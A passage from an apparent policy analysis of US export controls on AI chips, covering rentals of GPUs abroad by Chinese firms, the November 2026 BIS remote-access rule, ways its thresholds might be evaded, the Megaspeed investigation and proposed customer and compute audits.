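If the procurement notices included serial numbers, BIS could look up each chip's last registered owner and work forwards through the resellers. Without them, investigators have to start with the supplier. Some suppliers are better known than Shaanxi Bosuan. The Wire China found that, since 2022, at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids to supply buyers on the Entity List, though not every deal clearly included Nvidia products. Nvidia could question its own partners far more easily than a reseller it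 had never dealt with.

Northwestern Polytechnical also rented chips from Chinese companies. Its cybersecurity school paid 441,700 yuan for seven months' access to a server with eight H200s, or about 11 yuan ($1.50) per chip per hour. The management school paid almost exactly the same total for each H200 it bought.

### Which resales change a location reading?

A location check can detect a resale only if the resale changes where a chip is or whether it answers:

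| Resale | Location check | Registry | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers go to China before anyone switches them on | No reply, which becomes suspicious after a deadline | Names the front buyer, who cannot return the chips | Finds empty space or replicas |
| Chips run in Malaysia and then move to China | Late replies or none, from the next check onwards | Keeps the old owner until somebody reports the sale | Finds chips missing at the next visit |
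| A dealer in China sells licensed chips to a blacklisted university | Acceptable location | Probably keeps the old owner | Could find the new user if China allowed a visit |
| A front company keeps the chips at the declared site for someone else | Correct location | Correctly names the front company as legal owner | Finds every chip |

Smugglers can explain a missing reply by claiming that the chips are in storage, as Company-1 allegedly did. But at the rental price in Xi'an, an owner who stored 10,000 chips would forgo about $11 million a month. An honest company might leave its servers in boxes for a few weeks while it waits for a building or a power connection, but if half a billion dollars' worth of servers don't reply for half a year, a regulator should worry even if the owner can show a lease.

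If a front company kept its chips running, no replies would be missing. If the Singapore company were only a nominal owner, for example, its chips would still pass every location check and return request. The records would omit the real buyer from the first day, and no later check on the chips would reveal the omission.

Better location checks could make this arrangement more common, because they would make it riskier to move chips to Shenzhen but no riskier to leave them in Johor under another company's name. A Chinese firm that wanted only computing power would lose little by leaving the chips in Johor and using them over a network.

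## How does renting hide the user while every record stays correct?

In the version of the Johor cluster with a Chinese parent, the parent could be based in Hangzhou and never send anyone to Malaysia. Its engineers would log in to the subsidiary's account, copy their training data to the servers, start a run on 3,500 of the chips, and download the model when the run ends. Hangzhou is about 3,700 km away, so a command and its reply take at least 37 ms through fibre, which makes no difference to a run lasting several weeks.

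A model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is a file of about one terabyte at two bytes per parameter, and it takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. US rules no longer have a specific export classification for such a file. The Biden administration created one for some AI models in January 2025, but the government never enforced it, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on remote access removed it.

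Every check on the chips keeps giving the right answer. The chips reply promptly from Johor, the registry lists their true owner, and the Singapore company could deliver any chip that BIS asked to see.

By renting, the Hangzhou firm also avoids the risks of smuggling and doesn't have to find a building or electricity for the servers. But it depends on companies that can cut it off, as DayOne did with Speedmatrix.

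### A tenant with tenants of its own

In another version of this example, the Malaysian subsidiary has a Japanese parent, so the cloud firm's own customer raises no concern under the chip rules. The subsidiary rents whole servers with no software on them ("bare metal") and installs its own system for dividing them among users. It gives the software start-up access to 1,000 chips instead of 500. The start-up doesn't need them and sells the access to a laboratory in Shenzhen.

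| Party | What it learns from its own business | Last party it can name |
|---|---|---|
| Host of the building | How much electricity the servers use and who pays for the space | Cloud firm |
| Singapore company | Which operator has its chips, and perhaps the main lease | Cloud firm or subsidiary |
| Cloud firm | How busy the servers are and which account has them | Subsidiary |
| Subsidiary | Which of its customers has which chips | Start-up |
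| Start-up | Who pays for the 1,000 chips | Laboratory |

Each company in the table can truthfully name its own customer, but only the start-up can name the laboratory, and the start-up may not know who gives the laboratory its orders.

The cloud firm could try to identify the user from the internet addresses that connect to its servers, but the laboratory could connect through a VPN in Kuala Lumpur. The firm might also try to check what the chips are computing, but the H100's Confidential Compute system can encrypt a customer's work so that the operator cannot read it. Hospitals and banks have good reason to use this feature, and the laboratory could use it too.

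A ban on subletting would be easy to write into the contract, but it would exclude many ordinary customers. For example, a company that runs a chatbot on rented GPUs already lets its own users use those GPUs. The operator would have to distinguish between selling a finished service and selling raw computing power, and the two can look much alike from outside the servers.

### Chinese firms that rented chips abroad

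News organisations have reported several large rentals by Chinese companies. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal wrote that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. It had earlier signed for its rentals through a Singapore subsidiary, but at the data centre's request it switched to a new Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

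In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta, in servers bought by the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had gained access to Blackwell chips in Osaka through a third party. A Japanese company, Datasection, ran the site, and Tencent was to use much of Datasection's stock of about 15,000 chips.

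| User | Place | Reported size | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese AI company | Malaysia | 300 servers | 38 million, if each held eight H100s |
| INF Tech | Jakarta | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million |
| Tencent | Osaka | Much of a stock of 15,000 Blackwell chips | 540 million for the whole stock |

The last column assumes about 36,000 TPP for a Blackwell chip. All three sites would exceed the 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule if the Chinese users had most of the chips, but the reports came out long before the rule existed, when renting was generally legal.

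These cases closely resemble the Johor example. In Jakarta and Osaka, a registry could have correctly named a local owner while a company in China used the chips. In the Malaysian case, the tenant also changed on paper while the work stayed the same, and the data centre could hardly have been deceived, since it had asked for the change. Such rentals are hard to count because neither side has much reason to publicise them. Megaspeed also supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

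### Why renting was not exporting

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS left renting outside these controls. A tenant sends data and gets results, while the controlled processor stays where it is.

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS treated software similarly. A company that let foreigners use a program on its US server was not exporting anything, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

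That distinction works less well for AI training, because the trained model can be worth more to the user than the chips. Once a company has downloaded the model, it no longer needs the particular chips that produced it.

The gap became more obvious when BIS tightened the rules on deliveries but not on rentals. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026) dates the headquarters test to November 2023.

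BIS began asking about remote users in January 2026, but only for a different group of chips. According to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter seeking a licence to send Nvidia's H200 to China had to list any intended remote users that were located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or had their headquarters or ultimate parent there. An H200 in Johor needed no such list.

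### The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026

The new rule has the number RIN 0694-AK50 and adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. It does not declare renting to be an export. Instead, it regulates the chips that go into a rental business. A supplier or operator needs a licence when all of the following are true:

1. The items are controlled AI chips, computers that contain them, or certain related products, software or technology.
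2. Someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country.
3. The data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to or for companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.
4. The person making the export or transfer knows this at the time.

The rule applies wherever the data centre is, in Osaka as well as Johor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it covers "direct or indirect" access, so the laboratory's 1,000 chips, at 15.8 million TPP, count even though the cloud firm has no contract with the laboratory. BIS may still grant a licence, because it will judge applications case by case.

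The fourth condition limits what the third can achieve. As with sales to resellers, deliberate ignorance is no defence, and BIS expects "robust due diligence" on customers. But a cloud firm whose sensible enquiries turned up only a Malaysian company with a Japanese parent would probably not know about the laboratory. The start-up would know, but it might disregard US rules because it is small and far from Washington.

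Morrison Foerster point out that the cloud firm may need a licence if it begins serving Chinese companies above the threshold with chips that reached Johor years ago, even if it had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule either. Foreign products with little enough controlled American content often fall outside US export rules, but the new rule removes that exception when someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

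#### Existing customers

Data centres that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. A cloud firm in Johor could therefore still be serving such a tenant in early December 2026 while it applied. If it misses the deadline, it may "face future export restrictions", which would matter a great deal if it needs new Nvidia chips every year but much less if it does not plan to buy any more.

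The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had recently been more lenient about chips already in use. Its May guidance said that bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop using them (BIS, 2026). According to Hogan Lovells, this applied until further notice and included operators who might have received controlled chips without a valid licence.

#### The five added countries

The separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil applies whether or not anyone in China will use the chips, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The American companies' exemption requires monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

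The exemption covers only this requirement. An American cloud company could have chips delivered to Johor without a country licence, but would apparently still need a licence under section 744.24 if it knew it would rent 1,000 H100s to the laboratory.

Governments that tolerate evasion also face consequences, which BIS says include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export system. This gives Malaysia a strong reason to pass the data-centre monitoring law its trade minister has discussed, since it can obtain the cloud firm's records and the US government may not be able to.

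### How many chips reach the threshold?

BIS's earlier rules offer a way to check the conversion from TPP into chips. The January 2025 rule that BIS has now rescinded would have given many countries a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to about 50,000 high-end GPUs:

790,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 15,800 TPP per GPU

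The result matches the H100's score, which confirms that about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Newer chips are faster, so fewer are needed. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it about 36,000 TPP. At that rate, 334 B200s are enough, and they would fit in 42 eight-chip servers.

The threshold is low compared with the largest AI projects. At 40% of peak speed, 759 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. But a company can do serious work below the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. That would take about five months on 759 H100s. V3 was among the best open models at the time, though the leading models of late 2026 are far ahead of it.

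TPP also measures the chips' speed without counting how long a tenant keeps them. A tenant who rents 750 H100s for half a year stays under the threshold but gets about 12% more total computing than one who crosses it by renting 4,000 for a month.

### Splitting accounts and sites

The Hangzhou firm could try to stay below the threshold by having six front companies rent 667 chips each in Johor. Each account would come to about 10.5 million TPP. If the firm is the ultimate parent of all six, the accounts together still provide it with 63 million TPP, so the split makes the total harder for the cloud firm to notice but doesn't change the legal position.

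Whether the cloud firm notices depends partly on what the chips are used for. Chips that train one model together exchange results constantly, and between accounts this traffic would cross the cloud firm's own network. Constant traffic between the servers of six supposedly unrelated customers would give the firm clear reason to suspect a link. If each account trained a separate model or answered users' questions, there would be no such traffic.

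It is less clear how to count customers that really are unrelated. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. Two independent start-ups with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold if it covers all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, but both would be well below it if it applies to each customer separately. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the computing they provide to customers from the restricted countries, and identify the threshold and how computing is added up towards it as important subjects for public comments.

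Spreading the chips over several buildings of the same cloud firm would often fail too, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Most large cloud companies run their sites roughly this way. A company that kept each building's network separate might avoid having them counted together, but it would lose much of the convenience that its customers pay for.

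The Hangzhou firm would have a better chance if it rented 700 H100s from each of six unrelated cloud companies. It would then have 4,200 chips, more than the whole Johor cluster, but each company would provide only 11 million TPP and would not see the other five contracts. If the sites were not linked, none of the companies would seem to need a licence under section 744.24 for this tenant.

Slow connections make it difficult, but not impossible, to train a single model across six distant sites. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, trained small language models on eight separate groups of processors that communicated 500 times less than usual. If a tenant trained a model this way, a lawyer could argue that the tenant's software had turned the six sites into one linked data centre, although the cloud companies had never connected them. The argument would not apply to work that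 needs no coordination between sites, such as running finished models for customers.

US export law also forbids transactions intended to evade the rules, so deliberately splitting a large order could be illegal even if each part was below the threshold. Investigators would have to find all six contracts and then show that the tenant split the order for a reason other than price or availability.

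### How would an operator learn the tenant's parent?

The cloud firm in Johor could first require the Malaysian subsidiary to name its ultimate parent, say where the parent has its headquarters and supply supporting documents. It could then compare these with company registers and the source of the rent.

Cloud firms would have a manageable number of customers to investigate. At the price Northwestern Polytechnical University paid in Xi'an, about $1.50 per chip per hour, renting 760 chips costs roughly $830,000 a month. Few customers spend that much, and a cloud firm can afford to investigate each of them properly. It would make sense to investigate somewhat smaller customers too, since a firm splitting its orders would keep each order below that amount.

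A determined tenant could still give a misleading answer. The new Malaysian company in The Wall Street Journal's case had local directors and an offshore parent, so a cloud firm that checked only the first set of documents might have found no link to China. To learn more, the firm would have had to trace the offshore parent's owners and then find out where the company at the top has its headquarters.

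Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) warns that the EU's data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining some of the ownership information that BIS wants under its suspended 50% affiliates rule. A cloud firm looking for a customer's ultimate parent may need the same information. Parker Poe adds that no commercial screening tool can combine the stakes of owners on different restricted-party lists. That is less of a problem for the headquarters test, which does not depend on adding up percentages.

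The cloud firm has to rely on contracts for the layers below its own tenant. It can make the subsidiary promise to check its customers, report any change of parent and pass the same conditions on to anyone who resells the chips. If the start-up broke such a promise, the cloud firm could cite it as evidence of having taken care, and could close the account. But the promise would not reveal that the laboratory existed. To find that out, somebody would have to check the subsidiary's customer list and then the start-up's.

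The exemption for commercial recommender systems raises a different problem. A Chinese social media company could legitimately need thousands of GPUs to choose which videos to show people, and could use the same GPUs to train a language model at night. An operator that cannot see what its customers run would have to rely on their description of it.

### The arguments for and against the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. If a company cannot buy the chips without a licence because of what it might do with them, it should not be able to rent large numbers for the same purpose. BIS is particularly concerned about models that could help develop weapons, conduct espionage and cyberattacks, or spread disinformation.

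The argument is strong for training, since a model works equally well wherever its developer trained it. There is still a case for allowing some renting. Chips in Johor are easier to cut off than chips in Shenzhen, and a Chinese company that rents American hardware has less reason to buy from Huawei. But cutting off a tenant is useful only while it still needs the chips, and it may have moved its model to Hangzhou before anyone identifies it.

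Industry's objections are mostly about the cost and fairness of carrying out the policy. In August, Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, expected restrictions to create more compliance work for cloud companies and data centres in South-east Asia. This burdens small neoclouds more than Amazon or Microsoft, which already have large legal departments. A small firm may find it cheaper to turn away every tenant whose parent company is unclear, including some honest ones.

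Morrison Foerster also object to how the rule treats existing rentals, and call its statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". Data centres had signed long contracts based on BIS's earlier opinions. An operator could reasonably complain that it now has 90 days to get permission for something that was legal when it signed. BIS could answer that the 90 days are a concession, and that operators had seen the restrictions tightening since 2022.

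The government issued the rule as "interim final", a type that takes effect before public consultation and is often reserved for emergencies (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments are open until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS must now interpret and enforce a text that others drafted, including the parts about linked sites and totals that operators most need it to clarify.

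### The House bill on remote access

Congress could strengthen the policy by extending US export controls to remote access. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to do this, and ABC News reports that the House has passed it. Lawler argued that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud".

The bill would still matter now that the rule is in force. BIS can amend or withdraw its own rule, as it did with the January 2025 one, but only Congress can repeal a law. The bill would also remove the need to connect each rental to the export or transfer of a chip.

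That connection appears to leave a large gap inside the United States. If an American cloud company buys 4,000 H100s from an American seller and installs them in Virginia, nobody exports the chips or transfers them within a foreign country. It seems the laboratory in Shenzhen could then rent all 4,000 without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24, although renting 1,000 H100s in Johor would require one.

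## What does the Megaspeed case show?

Megaspeed International, a neocloud based in Singapore, became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia within three years of its founding. It put chips in Malaysia and Indonesia and rented computing power to Chinese companies. US officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that it broke the law. The case resembles the Johor example. Investigators have had to work without a chip registry.

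### Two changes of owner in 2023

Megaspeed began as the Singapore business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, describes two sales in 2023. 7Road first sold the business to a British Virgin Islands company owned by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November, that company sold it to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

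The sales changed Megaspeed's position under US export rules. As a subsidiary of 7Road, it would have had a Chinese ultimate parent and needed a licence for controlled chips. Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that the new Megaspeed was a Singapore company with no Chinese shareholders.

Huang's role after the second sale is less clear. Company filings listed her as managing director for only the first eight months, but she also called herself chief executive. Megaspeed has since said that she left in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

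### How many chips did Megaspeed buy?

Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024 to import chips. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) relays Bloomberg's count of the group's imports, which is much higher than the Times' count. The internal records that Reuters reviewed give a larger figure still:

| Source | Period | Amount | What it includes |
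|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | June 2024 to June 2025 | Nearly $2 billion | More than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix |
| Bloomberg, relayed by Cryptopolitan | 2023 to November 2025 | At least $4.6 billion, for 136,000 GPUs | Malaysian and Indonesian customs records |
| Reuters, in The Straits Times | 2024 and 2025 | About $13.3 billion | 110 internal entries, including deposits, loans and overlapping deals |

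The Reuters figure counts some money more than once, so it is not a total for chip purchases. The Bloomberg and Times figures are harder to reconcile. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system was due to start. If "most" means more than half of the $4.6 billion, Megaspeed spent more in those six weeks than the Times found for a whole year. Shipments to Indonesia may explain part of the difference, but one set of trade records could also be incomplete. C4ADS takes the $4.6 billion figure from press reports, so it does not confirm the figure independently.

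Most of the chips in the Times' count came from Aivres, a Californian server company. Aivres is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023. Legal experts told the Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it is an American company. The suspended 50% affiliates rule would not have changed this, since it covers only foreign companies.

Some of the hardware went to data centres in two Johor business parks, Sedenak and Nusajaya. The internal records also describe plans for 85 racks in Bangkok and a seven-year agreement, dated May 2025, for 96 megawatts of capacity from YTL.

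### The inspections

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department on 16 November 2026, summarised in Open Magazine's *US Vows Legal Action Against Megaspeed in Chip Probe*. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS officials inspected the company in person and interviewed Huang.

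CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the June inspection took place in Singapore with local law enforcement. The customs records placed the chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. Officials in Singapore could question managers and ask for documents, but they could not count hardware in another country.

| Date | Inspector | Reported result | Source |
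|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | BIS, in Johor | Nvidia equipment was still in boxes | The New York Times |
| June 2025 | BIS, in Singapore | Officials interviewed Huang | Open Magazine |
| October 2025 | Nvidia | "No evidence of diversion" | The New York Times |
| Mid-November 2025 | Nvidia | The GPUs were "where they are supposed to be" | Cryptopolitan |
| Mid-December 2025 | Nvidia | Nvidia had identified "substantially" all the products | Cryptopolitan |

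Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections and reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had confirmed there was no evidence of illegal transfers, according to The Times of India. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that the ministry denies having cleared the company and was working with Malaysian customs to find out whether any of the chips had left the country. Both accounts could be accurate, since an inspector can find no evidence of a violation without clearing the company.

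Nvidia's visits are useful evidence, but Nvidia had profited from the sales and would face awkward questions if the chips were missing. Its wording also became more cautious. If "substantially" all of the 136,000 chips meant 98%, for example, 2,720 chips worth about $92 million at the average import price would be unaccounted for.

### The investigations in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's police are investigating Megaspeed under local law. The Times of India describes the suspected offences as corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers. A supplier may rely on what a buyer says about its owners and customers, so the investigation could produce evidence about who controlled the chips even if none went to China. Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had not investigated Huang over alleged ties to China.

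Accounts of the US investigation differ. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department stopped its work after the lawyer intervened. According to the joint statement, the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The accounts could both be true if Commerce stopped its inquiry before or when Justice took over, but they leave different impressions of how hard the government was pursuing the case.

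On 23 November 2026, BIS issued a rule adding seven companies, including Speedmatrix, to the Entity List. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that BIS cited a risk of diversion to unauthorised users. BIS can list a company on the basis of risk alone, so the decision does not establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything. US officials had earlier told The New York Times that they suspected diversion but lacked conclusive evidence. The joint statement was similarly cautious, promising to prosecute "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

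### Imports after Nvidia stopped selling

Nvidia's ban did not stop its chips from reaching Megaspeed. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth after June 2025, as Stanciuc reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). The internal records include an $804 million order, dated July 2025, that Speedmatrix placed with Aivres for 249 modules with Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips. The amounts are close, so most of the imports may have come from this order.

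Nvidia can refuse to sell to a company, but it also has to stop server builders from supplying that company. BIS could have learned from a registry like the one in the 2025 CNAS draft that a company it was investigating was still receiving large shipments, though perhaps only after the chips had arrived.

### Were the chips where Megaspeed said they were?

Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs in Megaspeed's data centres, according to inventory details that Bloomberg obtained. More than half of the 136,000 imported chips, or at least 68,000, were Blackwells. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the number in storage matched the number missing from the data centres.

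A plausible innocent explanation is that Megaspeed bought its chips before it had room for them all and stored tens of thousands in warehouses. It bought most of them just before the expected permit system, when some of its data-centre space may not have been ready. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so 68,000 chips would need over 120 megawatts, more than the YTL agreement provided.

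But storage can also be a cover story, as prosecutors allege it was in the Super Micro case, and the boxes that BIS saw in September 2024 fit either explanation.

Chips in boxes cannot reply to a landmark server, but with a 30-day deadline for first replies, BIS could have had a list of chips that had not replied to ask about when it visited Singapore in June 2025. Officials would also have known how many chips were running in Malaysia and Indonesia, instead of relying on Nvidia's visits.

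Return requests would have been better for the chips in storage, since an owner can mail in a chip that has never been switched on. If a third of the 136,000 chips were missing, eight random requests would have had a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. However, BIS had no registry of serial numbers to choose from.

Serial numbers could also help investigators trace the chips in a newer report about Shanghai. Two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips at a data centre there linked to Huang, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). That link does not establish that the chips came from Megaspeed. The customs record that The New York Times printed gives a server's model, price and shipping number, but no serial numbers for its GPUs. If investigators obtained serial numbers from the Shanghai site, they could use a registry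 to check whether Speedmatrix had ever owned those chips. A match would be strong evidence of diversion, and a different owner would give investigators another company to look into.

Malaysia's search for re-exports may not settle the question. Malaysia announced in July 2025 that it would require permits to export or transfer Nvidia chips, but most of Megaspeed's Blackwells had arrived by then. Any that left before the change would not necessarily have a permit on file.

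### Who owned Megaspeed?

The documents name Tan as the ultimate owner through his shell company. If Speedmatrix had registered the chips it imported, a registry would have listed Speedmatrix, and company records would have linked it to Megaspeed and Tan. Every entry could have been accurate, and a location check would have added nothing.

Reporters who looked for Tan found little sign of him. *The Megaspeed Mystery* (Cheong and Lim, 2025) traced his investment company to a co-working space in Singapore, where a receptionist had no record of it. The New York Times found an accounting firm at the shell company's address, but the staff didn't know how to reach him. A human resources manager at Megaspeed's office told the newspaper that Tan was never there and most of the directors lived in China and seldom visited.

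A real owner can be hard to find and can leave the work to others. Megaspeed's funding is harder to explain. The company had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath, and later imported chips worth about 800 times that amount. Tan may have raised the money from lenders and customers, as many neoclouds do.

Nvidia's finding that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders does not show who chose its directors or funded it. C4ADS reported in September 2026 that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, which is a reason to investigate but does not establish that China controls the company. Nvidia's lawyer reportedly told a White House official that Huang was less important at Megaspeed than she claimed. Board minutes and bank mandates would be better evidence of her role than her job title or the lawyer's opinion.

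The headquarters test is also difficult to apply. Megaspeed's office is in Singapore's business district, but the Times found only two employees there on a weekday. If the directors made the important decisions in China, BIS could argue that the company's real headquarters was there. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to Commerce four days after the Times published its article online, asking it to investigate the company's "suspicious ownership." Neither Commerce nor Justice has publicly said who it thinks controlled Megaspeed.

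### Who used the computing power?

Alibaba is Megaspeed's best-documented customer. *MegaSpeed*, a short review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls Alibaba the primary customer. The reviewers could not get access to any Megaspeed cloud service to test it. One customer may have taken most of the capacity, but the service may also have sold out or not yet opened to the public.

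The internal records name Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, as a repeated customer, and some of its agreements closely match Speedmatrix's hardware orders. One covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered exactly 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. Another adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, with delivery due by 28 February 2026. Dividing this by the 249 GB300 modules in the July 2025 order gives:

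44,820 ÷ 249 = 180 petaflops per module

A rack of 72 GB300 chips performs 180 petaflops at 16-bit precision, or 2.5 petaflops per chip. The price of about $3.2 million per module is also consistent with each module being a full rack. Speedmatrix therefore appears to have ordered both sets of hardware to serve Apex, but the matching numbers do not prove that Aivres delivered the machines or that Apex used them.

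Apex also agreed to provide refundable deposits of about $3.45 million per machine. Two entries from March 2025 list deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. A few months later, Speedmatrix agreed to pay less than $3.45 million for each GB300 module, not counting extra components. If Apex paid the deposits, they could have covered most or all of the cost of the machines it planned to rent.

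Apex had a further claim on the equipment. Cheong and Liang found that Speedmatrix had pledged computer and network equipment to Apex on 18 June 2024 as security for certain obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026. In the Johor example, the lender with a claim on the chips and the tenant were separate companies, but Apex seems to have had the powers of both. Culper Research, a short-seller, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have used Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, so the pledge and the internal records are better evidence than its report.

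None of this necessarily makes Alibaba the beneficial controller of every chip. A large customer can pay in advance and take security because it fears that a young company will fail to deliver. Renting chips outside China was also generally legal for Chinese companies at the time. The law could apply differently if Megaspeed had bought the chips on Alibaba's behalf, and prosecutors would need the contracts and messages to show which arrangement the companies had.

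A tenant record would have shortened this part of the investigation considerably. If Megaspeed had been required to report its large customers and their ultimate parents, BIS could have learned about Apex and Alibaba in 2024, when the internal records show monthly service agreements worth about $14 million to $16 million each. Neither a location check nor any of the proposed registries would have provided those names. Under the November 2026 rule, the 44,820-petaflop agreement alone would be about 717 million TPP, 60 times the threshold.

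The record would have had to cover more than Speedmatrix's direct customers. The internal documents list about $300 million in cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, so Speedmatrix's accounts might list another Megaspeed company as the customer when the outside customer was Apex. Alibaba also sells cloud computing to other companies, so even a complete list of Megaspeed's customers might include Alibaba but not the companies that used the equipment through it. Reuters could not establish who ultimately used all the equipment.

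## Which records together could identify the controller?

Reporters used contracts, deposit records and a pledge over equipment to connect Alibaba to Megaspeed. Regulators could collect records like these routinely instead of relying on reporters to find them.

Avellar and Grunewald describe four checks that would gather evidence about users: closer checks on customers, audits of those checks, comparisons of a customer's declared use with its business, and audits of how much computing each customer receives. They wrote before the November 2026 rule on remote access and treated limits on cloud customers as a step BIS might take later. Whether an operator needs a licence can now depend on a tenant's ultimate parent, so the checks matter to operators as well as chip sellers.

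### Customer checks and their audits

Exporters usually ask a new customer for its name, address, date of incorporation, affiliations and accounts. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also collect the full ownership structure with percentages, the names of directors and large shareholders, the address where the chips will run, the intended use, and a statement that the use is not military. The exporter would then compare the names with US lists of restricted parties, search for hidden links, and send BIS a form confirming that it had verified the beneficial owners and resolved any red flags.

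The cloud firm in Johor could do the same with the Malaysian subsidiary, although nominees could still hide the parent. Out-of-date databases could also miss links, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS may eventually have to accredit the companies that run them.

A seller that wants the sale has a reason not to investigate the customer closely, so an independent auditor would review its work. The auditor's reports would follow a standard format so that BIS's computers could compare them with export licences and shipping records. If 4,000 chips had gone to a customer and BIS had no report on that customer, an official would get an alert. This would catch a missing report, but it wouldn't detect a well-prepared nominee.

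BIS already requires some chip factories to report every quarter on certain chip designers they work for, so regular reporting about customers would not be entirely new.

### Does the customer's business fit its computing?

A customer could also declare its line of business and the work it plans to run, and an auditor could check these against company registers and annual reports. At $1.50 per chip per hour, renting the whole Johor cluster would cost about $4.4 million a month, so if the subsidiary's accounts showed annual revenue of $2 million, someone else would have to be paying the rent.

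A parent could avoid this problem by buying an established company whose business justified the rent. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend the comparison mainly for customers in lower-risk countries, or alongside other checks. They add that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need unusual amounts of computing, so a customer's usage might never look odd.

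### Audits of the computing supplied

In the fourth check, the operator compiles its server logs and bills for each customer and calculates how many operations the customer's chips performed. If it can't measure how heavily the chips were used, it can assume a typical figure or estimate one from power consumption. It reports the totals to BIS or an auditor twice a year.

If the subsidiary rented all 4,000 H100s for six months, it would use about 17.5 million chip-hours. At 40% of peak speed, the report would show:

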